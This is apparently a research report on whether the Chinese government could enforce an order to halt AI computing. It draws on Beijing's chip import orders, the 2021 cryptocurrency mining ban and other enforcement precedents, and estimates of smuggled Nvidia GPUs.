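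Officials also seem to have met the 60% target for filling racks, since the rate was 71.4% six months after the deadline. But a rack counts as filled once it holds equipment, whether or not the equipment is working. Huxiu describes one western computing park that used less than half its capacity over a year and had filled under 20% of the racks in a new hall for 100,000 Chinese-made chips.

By then Beijing's aims had also changed. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, notes that the energy plan released in June 2026 treats computing as a way to use surplus wind and solar power. Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports that a top-level meeting in April called for more computing infrastructure. A local official who kept building in 2026 was following the latest instruction. Guizhou is a partial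 exception, because it has kept building despite high local debt and, according to The Strategist, has not made a profit on its data centres. Xi criticised this kind of investment, but it also serves the programme that Beijing created.

### Five decisions on Nvidia chips

Beijing's instructions on chips were narrower than its instructions on building data centres, and it gave several of them directly to companies. They began in August 2025 with Nvidia's H20, which officials suspected might have hidden functions, such as tracking users. According to The Tech Portal, officials sent notices requiring state-owned and private firms to explain any decision to use Nvidia hardware instead of a Chinese alternative. They objected most strongly to the H20's use in government and national-security projects. A private firm with a good explanation could apparently still buy the chip without disobeying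 the notice.

Sales figures suggest that many firms complied. The Jakarta Post's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025) reports that by November 2025 Nvidia put its share of China's AI chip market at zero, down from 95% in 2022. The United States was allowing H20 sales at the time, so its export controls alone do not explain the fall. However, Nvidia had an incentive to portray its position as dire, because its chief executive was lobbying Washington for permission to sell better chips.

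Nvidia still had 55% of China's AI server market in 2025 and Chinese firms had 41%, according to figures from the research firm IDC in eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China*. These full-year figures include several months before the H20 notices. Companies also had large stocks to draw on, and the reported notices did not tell them to stop using the H20s they already owned.

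The CAC issued a firmer instruction in September 2025, telling ByteDance, Alibaba and other large technology companies to stop testing and buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made to satisfy US export rules, and to cancel existing orders. The Tech Portal, citing the Financial Times, reports that several companies had been working with Nvidia's server partners to prepare the chip for use, and that they stopped. No exemption became public. This is good evidence that a regulator can get a prompt response from a few well-known companies, but complying only meant giving up a product they had not yet begun to use.

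Chinese technology firms still want Nvidia's chips, and if Beijing hoped they would give up American chips voluntarily, it has failed. About a year after Beijing's 2025 instruction, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion, according to CNA's November 2026 report *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The RTX Pro 5500 is a less powerful model that US rules allow. Ordering a different model does not breach the instruction, and Beijing can still stop the cards at the border.

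In the autumn of 2025 regulators ordered new data centre projects that had received any state money to use only Chinese AI chips. Sites less than 30% complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along. The order could affect many sites, because most Chinese data centres have received some state money. The Jakarta Post, which carried the Reuters report, could not establish which agency had issued the order or whether it applied nationwide.

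This order comes closest to a halt, because it required some operators to remove hardware they had already paid for. There is little public evidence that they complied. Developers suspended some projects before construction began, including one in a northwestern province where a private company with state funding had planned to use Nvidia chips, but these sites had no hardware to remove. The case-by-case rule protected the sites where removal would have been most expensive. Beijing also softened the effect in November 2025, when it began offering electricity subsidies of up to 50% to data centres that used Chinese chips, which generally need more power for the same work.

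Operators who wanted to evade the order could buy Nvidia's powerful H200 and B200 chips, which the United States then barred from China but which were widely available there through unofficial dealers. A site could in theory pass an inspection with Chinese chips and install other chips later, but it is unknown whether any site did so.

In late November 2025, The Information, a technology publication, reported that regulators had separately barred ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, from using Nvidia chips in its new data centres. There is little public evidence on whether ByteDance has complied. If the bar covers only its own buildings, the company could get round it by leasing, and Olcott and Wu describe ByteDance as the largest source of demand for leased computing infrastructure. It can also train models abroad. Beijing later let ByteDance import a better Nvidia chip than the ones it had told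 the company to avoid, so the bar has not been absolute.

That chip was the H200, which has about the same computing speed as an H100 but more memory. In late 2025, the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell it to approved Chinese customers, but Beijing then held up the imports. In July 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible. That month, Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited quantities for training. Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and the companies were to prefer Chinese chips for inference. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to ease a temporary shortage of training capacity without giving up on self-sufficiency.

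ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Beijing was granting import licences case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, understood that each company had US permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland.

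By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to two people cited in the Reuters report that CNA carried. This is the strongest evidence of Beijing's control over chips. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that mainland China has about 1.8 million H100e, so the government was keeping out enough compute to increase the mainland's total by a third. Demand for the chips was intense, and at the end of October an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) on the mainland, about three times as much as a year earlier. The Hong Kong stock would fill 75,000 servers, worth about 450 billion yuan at that price, although releasing them would certainly lower the price.

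Three people told Reuters that small quantities of the chips had still reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes, though none could give a number. The high price gives smugglers a reason to bring in more, but it also suggests that they have not been able to meet demand. The stockpile mainly shows that Beijing can stop chips at the border, since a company cannot install a chip that customs officers will not release. Beijing would have no such barrier to stop an operator from using a machine already running in its own building.

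### How concentrated is ownership?

The chip orders worked on a handful of companies. Whether a halt order could work the same way depends on how much of China's compute those companies hold, and nobody has published a reliable figure. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but it puts all Chinese customers into one category and leaves out smuggled chips and compute rented abroad. ChinaTalk breaks down China's compute by where the chips came from, not by who holds them. Neither gives a separate figure for the three state carriers.

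Purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip suggest, indirectly, that ownership is fairly concentrated. Firms such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent stockpiled over 1 million H20s in 2024, according to the research firm Omdia in TechIntelPro's *China hyperscalers push AI innovation despite GPU limits*. That would be about two-thirds of the 1.5 million that ChinaTalk counts. But a million H20s equal only about 150,000 H100 equivalents, or 8% of the compute on the mainland. The figures are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts all Nvidia chips legally delivered to China that year at roughly 1 million, which would leave almost none for buyers outside the large firms if both estimates were exact.

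Investment is a broader measure. Huxiu puts planned spending for 2026 at over 200 billion yuan for Alibaba, about 180 billion for Tencent and at least 300 billion for ByteDance, or about $100 billion in total. The research firm Rhodium Group expects all listed Chinese companies to invest about $139 billion in AI infrastructure this year, according to Báo Mới's *'Cứ điểm mới' của Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese news report. Adding about $45 billion for ByteDance, which is not listed, brings the total to about $184 billion, and the three internet firms account for about 55% of that.

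The true share is probably lower, because the total leaves out Huawei, DeepSeek and the unlisted companies that local governments use to build data centres, and because the three firms spend some of their money abroad. But the total includes the three carriers, whose own clusters would count towards any group of companies that Beijing could instruct directly.

Control over computing work is probably concentrated in fewer hands than ownership of the machines. Ma suggests that China's large technology firms may rely as much on state-backed data centres as on their own, which would help explain why the top American firms outspend the four largest Chinese ones by roughly eight to one. Xie Rendong, an executive at Tencent's financial cloud business, puts rented compute at 5% of total supply but expects it to reach 30% within three years, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector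 Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*. Both claims could be true if the firms often rent the building and install their own chips. Either way, when ByteDance's work runs in someone else's data centre, Beijing can tell ByteDance to stop it without relying on the data centre's owner.

The internet firms and carriers probably account for a larger share of the compute in use than of the compute installed. Suppose that they own half of China's AI chips and keep 90% of them busy, while local centres own the other half and keep 30% busy. The local centres would do a quarter of the work. If every large company obeyed a halt order and the local centres stopped just 60% of their work, the order would stop 90% of the total. The real numbers are unknown, but the large clouds reportedly have a shortage of compute and the local centres a surplus, which fits this pattern. About ten organisations plausibly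 run more than half of the AI computing on the mainland.

This considerably weakens the argument about local shirking, because an order to Alibaba doesn't have to pass through provinces, cities and counties. The CAC can instruct the company directly, as it did over the RTX Pro 6000D, and a few inspectors could stay at each of its largest sites. Its managers also know that regulators can hurt its other businesses, such as online shopping and payments, which they couldn't do to a small county-owned data centre.

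Smuggled chips may make China's compute less concentrated, however. They may account for about a third of the total, according to Epoch AI's summary of its own research in *Geopolitics of AI*. If small private owners held all of those chips, and large firms and carriers held 80% of the rest, large firms and carriers would hold only about 53% of the total. Their share would be higher if large firms also bought smuggled chips, as they may well have.

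Big companies can also bargain with senior officials instead of evading orders. In 2026 the government allowed them to buy H200s after they had gone without for months. During a halt, they would have good access to ministers and could ask for exemptions for uses such as medical research or services that banks depend on. Because there are only a few of these companies, Beijing can easily give them orders, but it also finds their objections harder to ignore.

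Idle local centres are another difficulty, because a developer that had to stop work elsewhere might move there. Their managers need customers and may not ask many questions. A large training run would usually fail there because, as the ifeng essay notes, a badly connected cluster of 1,000 chips can do less useful work than a well-tuned one of 200. Smaller experiments and inference would be easier to run.

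### From "do not buy" to "switch off"

Local governments would probably obey a halt order better than their record on building suggests. Beijing told them both to build computing capacity and to avoid waste, and they followed the first instruction, which came with a numerical target. A halt order would be much harder to misread. Many of their centres would also lose little by obeying. The half-empty centre in western China costs more than 30 million yuan a year to run, and switching it off would save some of the electricity. Its debts would remain, though, so a city might fight hard to keep its few paying customers.

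The bias runs the other way for the internet firms, because each chip order left them with alternatives: the H20s they already had, Chinese chips, leased machines or data centres abroad. Regulators asked them to change hardware, never to do less AI work. A halt would remove most of those alternatives at once. If the three firms' 680 billion yuan of planned investment in 2026 loses its value evenly over five years, each month of a complete halt would waste about 11 billion yuan of it, before counting lost customers. The firms' quick obedience over the RTX Pro 6000D does not show that they would accept losses on that scale.

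Secretly breaking a halt on training would also bring a larger reward than secretly buying a forbidden chip. The chip gives a company a slightly better machine than its rivals have, but a developer that kept training after all its rivals had stopped could come out of the halt with the best model in China. The temptation is greatest for the companies that have been easiest to control so far.

Compliance with an order to halt training would be harder to check in one respect, because an engineer can restart a run overnight. Imports and construction leave traces that take weeks to hide, such as customs records and half-finished buildings. But staff can stop a run in minutes, whereas Beijing took more than a year to slow construction and still did not stop it. An inspector who found a large cluster still drawing full power the morning after a halt order would therefore already have evidence of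 noncompliance.

The order to remove foreign chips would be a better guide than any of these if its results were known. It applied to hardware already in place, it cost the operators money, and officials could check compliance by opening a server. If most of the affected sites removed their chips on time, Beijing would have good reason to expect them to obey an order to switch machines off. If they kept the chips and reported otherwise, operators could evade even a clear order on a subject that Xi cares about. So far, the only reported changes of plan are at projects that had not started construction and had no chips to remove.

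## What happened when Beijing ordered other activities to stop?

In 2021 Beijing banned cryptocurrency mining, ordering people to switch off computers that were earning money. Most of the industry, which was spread across several provinces, shut down within weeks, though part of it later came back. This is the closest precedent for a halt order. Three other orders, on factories, steel mills and villas, help explain why the mining ban worked as well as it did and why its effect faded.

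### The orders of 2021

Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, keeps its accounts without a central bank by having machines around the world compete to add each new batch of transactions to a shared record. The machines guess numbers until one passes a mathematical test, and the winning machine's owner receives new bitcoins. This is called mining. The hashrate is the number of guesses per second, usually given in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is a billion billion guesses. Miners use chips that can do nothing else, and they go where electricity is cheap. In China they used coal power in Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia and hydropower in Sichuan. Some local governments gave tax deductions and cheap power to mining sites that called themselves data centres or cloud computing firms.

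Inner Mongolia, which had missed its energy-saving targets, acted first. In February 2021 its planners proposed closing every cryptocurrency mining site by the end of April. The central government followed on 21 May, when Vice-Premier Liu He chaired a meeting of the State Council's financial stability committee. The official summary, gov.cn's *Vice-premier calls on preventing financial risks* (2021), mentions mining in part of one sentence, among instructions on small banks, the stock market and the exchange rate. It gives no deadline, penalty or responsible agency. Officials acted partly because demand from miners had encouraged illegal coal extraction, which endangered lives and undermined Xi Jinping's environmental goals, according to a Bloomberg report in Fortune, *What helped spur China’s crypto crackdown?* (2021).

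The provinces acted without waiting for details. On 9 June officials in Changji, a prefecture in Xinjiang, told miners in a large industrial park to stop that day. Qinghai and Yunnan announced their own measures within days. On 18 June Sichuan gave power companies two days to cut off 26 suspected mining projects. Sichuan's order was the strongest evidence of compliance, because its mines ran largely on hydropower and the rainy season, when that power is cheapest, was just beginning.

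Detailed national rules came only in September, after the big sites had closed. The NDRC and ten other central bodies banned new mining projects and barred power companies from supplying miners. They also made the ban on new projects a criterion for judging how well local governments saved energy, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021) notes that the power ban singled out small hydropower companies, which could otherwise have sold electricity to miners through private lines.

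The September notice was milder on existing mines than the provinces' earlier measures. It called for an orderly exit and added 0.30 yuan per kilowatt-hour to miners' electricity price in the meantime. Inner Mongolia set a surcharge of 1 yuan and Sichuan 2 yuan, where businesses normally pay 0.6 to 0.8 yuan. The notice ranks below formal law and does not make mining a crime, but the courts gave it more force by refusing to uphold mining contracts. After one such case, a Beijing court wrote to Sichuan's planners about the mines involved, and officials there promptly demolished them.

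The crackdown on mining was still unfinished in November 2021. *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway* (Ouyang, 2021) reports that an NDRC spokeswoman, Meng Wei, said that month that the commission would next concentrate on industrial-scale mining and on state-owned organisations that mined. Four days earlier, Peking University (2021) had told its departments that higher authorities had noticed mining on some of its machines. Most of these machines were infected with malware that mined for somebody else. The authorities had therefore detected mining that the machines' own users often did not know about and that could have used only a little power.

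Other mining projects posed as cloud computing or data centres to escape supervision, according to a commentary on the Chinese news site Huanqiu. In June 2022, a year after the big closures, Shanghai's economy and informatization commission was still asking the city's data-centre operators to check their own sites and sign a pledge not to mine. Operators who broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit record. The commission promised continued monitoring, but its first step relied on operators to report on themselves and their customers.

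### How much mining stopped?

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, part of the University of Cambridge's business school, published the best-known estimates. Most miners belong to pools, which combine their members' guesses, share the rewards, and can see each connected miner's internet address. The centre's *Methodology* explains that three or four pools added up their members' hashrate by country and passed the totals to the researchers, who applied them to the whole network. These pools handled only 32% to 38% of the world's hashrate, and most of them had once been based in China.

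China's share of bitcoin mining was already falling before the ban, from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, according to *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021). It was effectively zero in July and August 2021. It jumped to 22.3% in September and was 21.1% in January 2022, according to *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022).

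Both the zero and the sudden rebound are doubtful, because an internet address is easy to disguise. A miner in Sichuan who connects through a server in Frankfurt appears to be in Germany. In August 2021 the pools' data put over 9% of the world's mining in Germany and Ireland, where the Cambridge researchers knew of no significant mines. The researchers also doubted that anyone could build or find so many hidden sites in a month. They thought it more likely that many miners had carried on in secret behind foreign addresses and gone back to Chinese ones once they felt safer. Miners benefit from using a nearby server because it reduces delays, which cost them money.

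The network's total hashrate is better evidence, because analysts can work it out from how quickly miners solve the puzzles, without knowing where the miners are. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that it fell by 38% in June 2021. If China had 46% of the hashrate before the ban and mining elsewhere stayed the same, about 83% of Chinese mining stopped. The true figure could be higher, because American mining was growing at the time and would have hidden part of the fall.

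The September rebound gives a similar estimate. China's reported hashrate rose from about zero to 30.5 EH/s in one month, but the Cambridge figures imply that the whole network grew by only about 16 EH/s. Unless miners elsewhere shut down on a large scale, at least 14 EH/s of China's reported increase was already running in August but attributed to other countries. China had roughly 69 EH/s before the ban (46% of a network of about 149 EH/s), so about a fifth of its mining had probably survived the summer or restarted very quickly. Both calculations are rough, but they suggest that a brief order in a meeting summary stopped around four-fifths of the industry within weeks, well below the 100% in the pool data.

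The ban's effect did not last. By January 2022 China's reported hashrate was about 40 EH/s, more than half its level before the ban. Some of this growth may have come from faster machines, and pools with Chinese roots may overrepresent Chinese miners. But underground miners were clearly still operating. They worked in small, scattered sites and often took electricity from sources outside the public grid, such as a small dam with no other customer.

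The Cambridge pool data end there. More recent estimates come from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor. It combines pool data with data on sales of mining machines and the software installed on them, so its figures are not directly comparable with Cambridge's. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) puts China at 14.1% of world mining in the last quarter of 2025, behind only the United States and Russia. The press described this as a revival at the time, but China's share had been 13.8% a quarter earlier, and most of the increase in its hashrate matched the growth of the whole network.

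By January 2026 the estimate had fallen to 11.7%. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) attributes what remained to "underground and semi-tolerated operations". The latest figure, for mid-2026, is 12.2%, or about 115 EH/s. In *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, Philpot (2026) calculates that this is 8% less than a year before and cites continued enforcement in Xinjiang. Bitcoin's lower price probably contributed too, because it had fallen by about half since October 2025 and owners worldwide were switching off older machines.

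Five years after the ban, China's share of world mining is about a quarter of what it was in April 2021, if the two sets of estimates are close enough to compare. The reduction is real and has lasted, but China still has the world's third-largest mining industry, even though its government has formally marked mining for elimination. The term "semi-tolerated" suggests that some local officials know where the machines are, and so that mining survives partly for reasons other than the difficulty of detecting it.

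As predicted earlier, compliance was best at large sites, which were easy to find, and weakened over time. Contrary to another prediction, vague wording did not visibly reduce compliance. The order of 21 May was very vague, yet provinces acted on it within three weeks. They may have found it easy to guess what Beijing wanted, because mining used energy they were under pressure to save and employed very few people.

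### The Xiao Yi case

Xiao Yi was the Communist Party secretary of Fuzhou, a city in inland Jiangxi province, from 2015 until March 2021. ForkLog's *Former Jiangxi official Yi Xiao sentenced to life in prison for corruption* reports that he helped mining companies operate there from 2017 to 2021, and that the court that later convicted him said this had caused serious losses to state assets.

According to Chinese media accounts of the case, the main company, Genesis Technology, had more than 160,000 mining machines at its peak and used about a tenth of the city's electricity between 2017 and 2020. The accounts say Xiao arranged money and power for the company, then hid what the power was for by having city departments produce false statistical reports and move the company's electricity use into a different category. Higher-level officials who relied on the city's figures would have seen a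 large consumer of power, but not that it was mining.

In May 2021, two months after he left the post, the Party's discipline inspectors announced that they were investigating him. They have not said publicly what led them to him, and they may have started with his bribes and found the mining later. The Party expelled him that November. Caixin's *Senior Provincial Official Pleads Guilty to Graft and Flouting Crypto Ban* (2022) reports that he pleaded guilty in December 2022 to taking more than 125 million yuan in bribes and to breaking the rules on mining. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court sentenced him to life in prison in August 2023, according to Caixin's *Ex-Provincial Official Gets Life for Bribery and Aiding Crypto Mining* (2023).

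Nearly all of the scheme came before the 2021 ban, when the central government disapproved of mining but had not yet prohibited it nationwide, so the case is not mainly one of defying the ban. He probably received a life sentence more for the bribes than for the mining, since Chinese courts regularly impose life terms for bribery on that scale. Other officials would still have noticed that prosecutors had added mining to the charges.

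The case matters more as evidence of concealment. Mining machines of that period typically drew about 1.4 kilowatts each, so 160,000 running together would have needed about 224 megawatts. An H100 also needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. A city leader therefore disguised, for around four years, a load big enough for 160,000 H100s, or about 9% of all the AI compute thought to be in mainland China. He could do this because his own subordinates compiled the numbers. Before 2021, few people in the capital had much reason to ask how a company in Fuzhou used its electricity, but during a halt Beijing would be actively looking.

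### Factories, steel and villas

In November 2014 Beijing hosted the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) group. To clear the city's smog, officials shut thousands of factories in the capital and surrounding provinces for about ten days, stopped work on building sites and kept roughly half of all cars off the road each day. The city's environmental bureau measured an average of 43 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre over the first 12 days of November, about 55% less than a year earlier. Favourable winds account for some of the difference, but researchers who allowed for the weather still found a large effect from the closures. This is unusually solid evidence of compliance because the air readings did not depend on what factory managers reported.

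The factories reopened after the summit, and heavy smog was back before the end of the month. People in Beijing were already using "APEC blue" as slang for something lovely that would not last. The closures show how well local officials can carry out an order when it applies for a short time, has a known end date and concerns the top leader's personal prestige. A factory owner could plan for ten lost days and make up much of the output later. An AI developer under a one-month halt would be in a similar position if it believed the halt would end on schedule.

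The campaign against illegal steel took longer and cost those it affected more. Small mills used induction furnaces, which melt scrap metal with an electric current, to make cheap and often substandard steel for construction. Beijing had been telling them to close since the early 2000s, but for more than a decade local governments that wanted the jobs and taxes let them stay open. In late 2016 the State Council investigated a mill in Jiangsu province and punished many officials, including a vice-governor. It gave mills nationwide until 30 June 2017 to shut the remaining furnaces.

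By that date officials reported that they had closed about 140 million tonnes of annual capacity, more than the steel output of the United States. Local governments supplied the numbers, so some scepticism is reasonable, but market changes were consistent with real closures. Scrap metal piled up and became cheap, scrap exports rose, and licensed mills sold more steel at higher prices. Inspectors returned repeatedly in later years and found a few furnaces operating again. This is the most encouraging precedent for Beijing because inspectors found most of the mills, even though much of the illegal output had never appeared in official statistics, once the government had made an example of people who protected them.

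Developers had illegally built villas on protected slopes of the Qinling mountains, south of the city of Xi'an in Shaanxi province. In May 2014 Xi Jinping sent a written instruction to deal with them. According to a documentary that state television made with the Party's discipline inspectors, Shaanxi's leaders did not properly discuss it. Local officials counted 202 villas and reported the problem solved, while building continued. Xi had to issue six instructions in all before Beijing sent in a team under a senior discipline official in July 2018. The team found nearly 1,200 villas, and demolition crews removed almost all of them within months.

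This case counts against the theory's prediction that officials rarely evade orders that Xi personally backs and that inspectors can easily check. Anyone could see the villas by walking up the hill, but until 2018 Beijing left the counting to the officials who had allowed them to be built, some of whom had personal reasons to protect the developers. Who does the inspecting therefore matters more than how easily a violation can be seen. A large AI cluster could be as conspicuous as a villa and survive for the same reason, although a four-year delay is hard to imagine for an order that Beijing considered an emergency.

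| Order | Speed | Depth | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency mining, 2021 | Weeks at large sites | About four-fifths of hashrate at first | Partial; over half of the earlier hashrate reported again by January 2022 |
| APEC factory closures, 2014 | Days | Fine particles down about 55% on a year earlier, partly because of the weather | About ten days, as planned |
| Induction-furnace steel, 2017 | About six months, after more than a decade of evasion | Nearly complete, by official count | Mostly lasting, with repeat inspections |
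| Qinling villas, 2014 to 2018 | Four years of evasion, then months | Slight until 2018, then nearly complete | Lasting, because crews destroyed the buildings |

In the steel and villa cases, Beijing succeeded only after it stopped relying on local reports and punished, or visibly threatened, senior people. Both results also lasted because workers destroyed equipment or buildings. The mining ban was quicker but left most of the machines intact, so their owners could sell them, export them or run them where they were less likely to be noticed. An order to halt AI computing would have the same weakness if it left the GPUs in their racks.

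These four cases are not a representative sample of Beijing's orders, because they are famous for ending in striking success or scandal. Many less dramatic orders have probably been partly obeyed and partly neglected, without anyone measuring the results.

### How AI clusters differ from mining machines

The mining ban is an imperfect guide to a halt order on AI, because AI clusters differ from mines in more than cost. Both need electricity and cooling, and some mining companies outside China are now converting their sites to AI. But each mining machine guesses numbers on its own, exchanging almost no data with other machines and needing only a slow internet connection. An owner can split 10,000 machines among a hundred barns and keep nearly all of the income, which is how China's underground miners survived.

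Splitting up a training cluster would make it unsuitable for training large models, because the chips in a large run must exchange results constantly. If an owner moved 10,000 GPUs into a hundred barns, each barn could run experiments or finished models, but none could train a leading model in a reasonable time. Large-scale training would therefore have to stay at the kind of site where the mining ban worked best. Inference, like mining, can be spread across small sites more easily than training can, so a ban on all AI operation would probably leave many small users still running, much as the mining ban left many small miners.

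Miners were also highly mobile, trucking machines from Xinjiang to Sichuan for the rainy season each year and back again afterward. Rauchs found that in a single season in 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1%, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1% to 9.6%. After the ban, many of the machines left the country. Global hashrate recovered by 20% in July and August 2021 and was almost back to its old level by the end of the year.

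GPU servers fit on a truck as well as Bitcoin mining machines do, but rebuilding a big cluster requires new cabling and cooling, then weeks of testing. Customs officers who can keep H200s out of the mainland could presumably also stop servers from leaving. An AI developer has a simpler option, which is to leave the machines behind and send the work to a data centre abroad. Its most valuable assets are its staff, its data and its model, which can all cross a border without the hardware. A Bitcoin miner could not leave its machines behind so easily, because its business consisted of owning them and finding cheap power for them.

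A Bitcoin mining machine costs a few thousand dollars, while an eight-chip H200 server costs more than a hundred times as much. An owner would be more reluctant to risk confiscation of such a server, but would also lose far more by leaving it idle. How the owner gets paid may matter more than the amount. The Bitcoin network automatically and anonymously pays whoever solves the puzzle, so a hidden machine earns income from its first day. A secretly trained model earns nothing until someone uses it. A developer could keep it for internal work or wait for the halt to end, but selling access during the halt would raise questions about where the model came from.

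Shutting down AI machines would also require somewhat more care than shutting down mining machines. A mine that loses power without warning loses only income. Ethan Vera, Luxor's chief operating officer, told Philpot that miners can power down instantly when the grid is short of electricity, which the AI capacity replacing them cannot yet do. This is a minor problem if engineers shut the run down themselves. It would be more serious if officials who could not reach the engineers had the power company cut the supply, as Sichuan did in 2021.

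The greatest difference between the mining ban and an AI halt is that Beijing never wanted mining. Officials thought it wasted electricity and contributed little to the economy, and closing it helped provinces meet their energy targets. In its September 2021 notice, the NDRC told local governments to distinguish miners carefully from legitimate digital industries such as cloud computing and big data. An AI halt would fall on those protected industries. Miners could pose as data centres, but inspectors could expose them by finding machines that could only mine. A developer that broke a ban on training would already be in a real data centre with ordinary AI hardware, so inspectors could not identify it by its machines. Unlike the mining towns, its city government could also cite Beijing's own plans for more computing.

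## How many smuggled GPUs are in China?

Smuggled GPUs probably supply about a third of China's AI compute. A halt order from Beijing would probably miss far fewer GPUs than were smuggled, because the export controls that smugglers evade are American and some owners have described their chips in documents for Chinese officials.

### How the chips reach China

The United States has restricted sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The restricted chips include the A100, the H100 and the newer Blackwell generation, whose B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e. Nvidia could sell the H800 to China until the 2023 rules took effect. An H200 that arrived in 2024 without a licence still counts as smuggled, although Washington has since allowed some H200 sales.

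Most known cases begin with an apparently legal sale to a company outside China. In the largest, US prosecutors in March 2026 charged three men tied to Super Micro, a Silicon Valley company that builds Nvidia chips into servers. According to the summary of the indictment in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), prosecutors allege that the men sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that could not have stored or used so many, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. The only servers that prosecutors specifically say reached China were worth $510 million and arrived in April and May 2025. The charges are unproven, and Super Micro says it is cooperating with the investigation.

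Cloud firms can also divert chips, because they have a legitimate reason to buy in bulk. Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia and had imported at least 136,000 GPUs by November 2025. Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. A letter from Senator Cotton's office cites a report that US officials found export-controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Someone may have planned to ship the chips on, or installation may simply have been slow.

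The missing 50,000 chips may not be in China. Nvidia later said it had located missing hardware while inspecting more warehouses, but it would not say how many chips, according to Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US' probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case*. Megaspeed denies smuggling and says Singapore's investigation ended without action against it. But Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said on 30 October 2026 that the investigation was continuing, according to *Chinese Firm Founded by Alice Huang Acquired Smuggled Nvidia Chips* (Mohan, 2026). The US government put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist in November, which is not a finding of guilt.

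A second Singapore cloud firm, Aperia, faces criminal charges. Prosecutors there allege that its officers told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the final user of servers it bought between November 2023 and February 2025. Aperia denies wrongdoing, and its chief executive has pleaded not guilty.

Smaller schemes use shell companies. In October 2024 a firm called Hao Global paid Lenovo $10.8 million for 60 H100 baseboards, circuit boards that each hold up to eight GPUs. The Wire China reports that a man named Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the user was in the United States, although the buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then to Hong Kong. In a Florida case, prosecutors said two men set up a fake property company in Tampa and sent 400 A100s to China through Thailand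 and Malaysia, according to Fortune (2026).

Transshipment, or routing goods through a third country, hides their destination from the exporter. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Investigators at All Eyes on Wagner (2025) similarly found that a Vietnamese company linked to a Chinese electronics firm had shipped A100s in batches of 8 and 16 to a company in Hong Kong.

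Inside China, dealers sell the chips openly. More than 70 distributors were advertising restricted chips online in 2024, many promising delivery within weeks, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Underground network smuggles Nvidia's AI GPUs into China despite US sanctions*. One supplier, a student, carried six Nvidia cards from Singapore in his luggage. The trade has since grown. The Financial Times reported that dealers sold more than $1 billion of smuggled chips between April and July 2025, when US rules also blocked Nvidia's H20. One dealer, Gate of the Era, accounted for nearly $400 million of that.

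### Estimating the total

Epoch AI has published the most detailed estimate of how much compute had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The estimate excludes machines abroad that Chinese customers rent. Epoch estimated the total twice, once from evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and once from evidence of dealers selling them in China. Nearly every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

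The first estimate starts with a database of publicly alleged cases, which together come to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Super Micro case accounts for about 141,000 H100e and the Megaspeed case for 111,000, so two unproven cases make up 89% of the total. Epoch cites a plea deal only for Hao Global's 1,776 H100s, well under 1% of the total. The number of dealers in China suggests that far more chips are smuggled than defendants have admitted to.

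Epoch discounts the allegations before extrapolating from them. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in Super Micro servers went to China, and that between zero and 50,000 Megaspeed chips were diverted. It then multiplies the total by a factor for inaccurate reporting, with a middle value of 80%. In a simplified version of this calculation, taking the midpoint for each of the two big cases and counting the smaller ones in full gives about 191,000 H100e, which the 80% factor reduces to about 153,000.

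The next step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of smuggled compute that investigators and journalists have found. Epoch's middle value is about 25%, which turns 153,000 H100e into about 610,000. A rate of 10% would give 1.5 million, 60% would give 255,000, and 80% would give about 190,000. Epoch gives its 90% range for the rate as 10% to 80% in one place and 10% to 60% in another. Its full simulation has a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so uncertainty about the detection rate alone could produce nearly the whole range.

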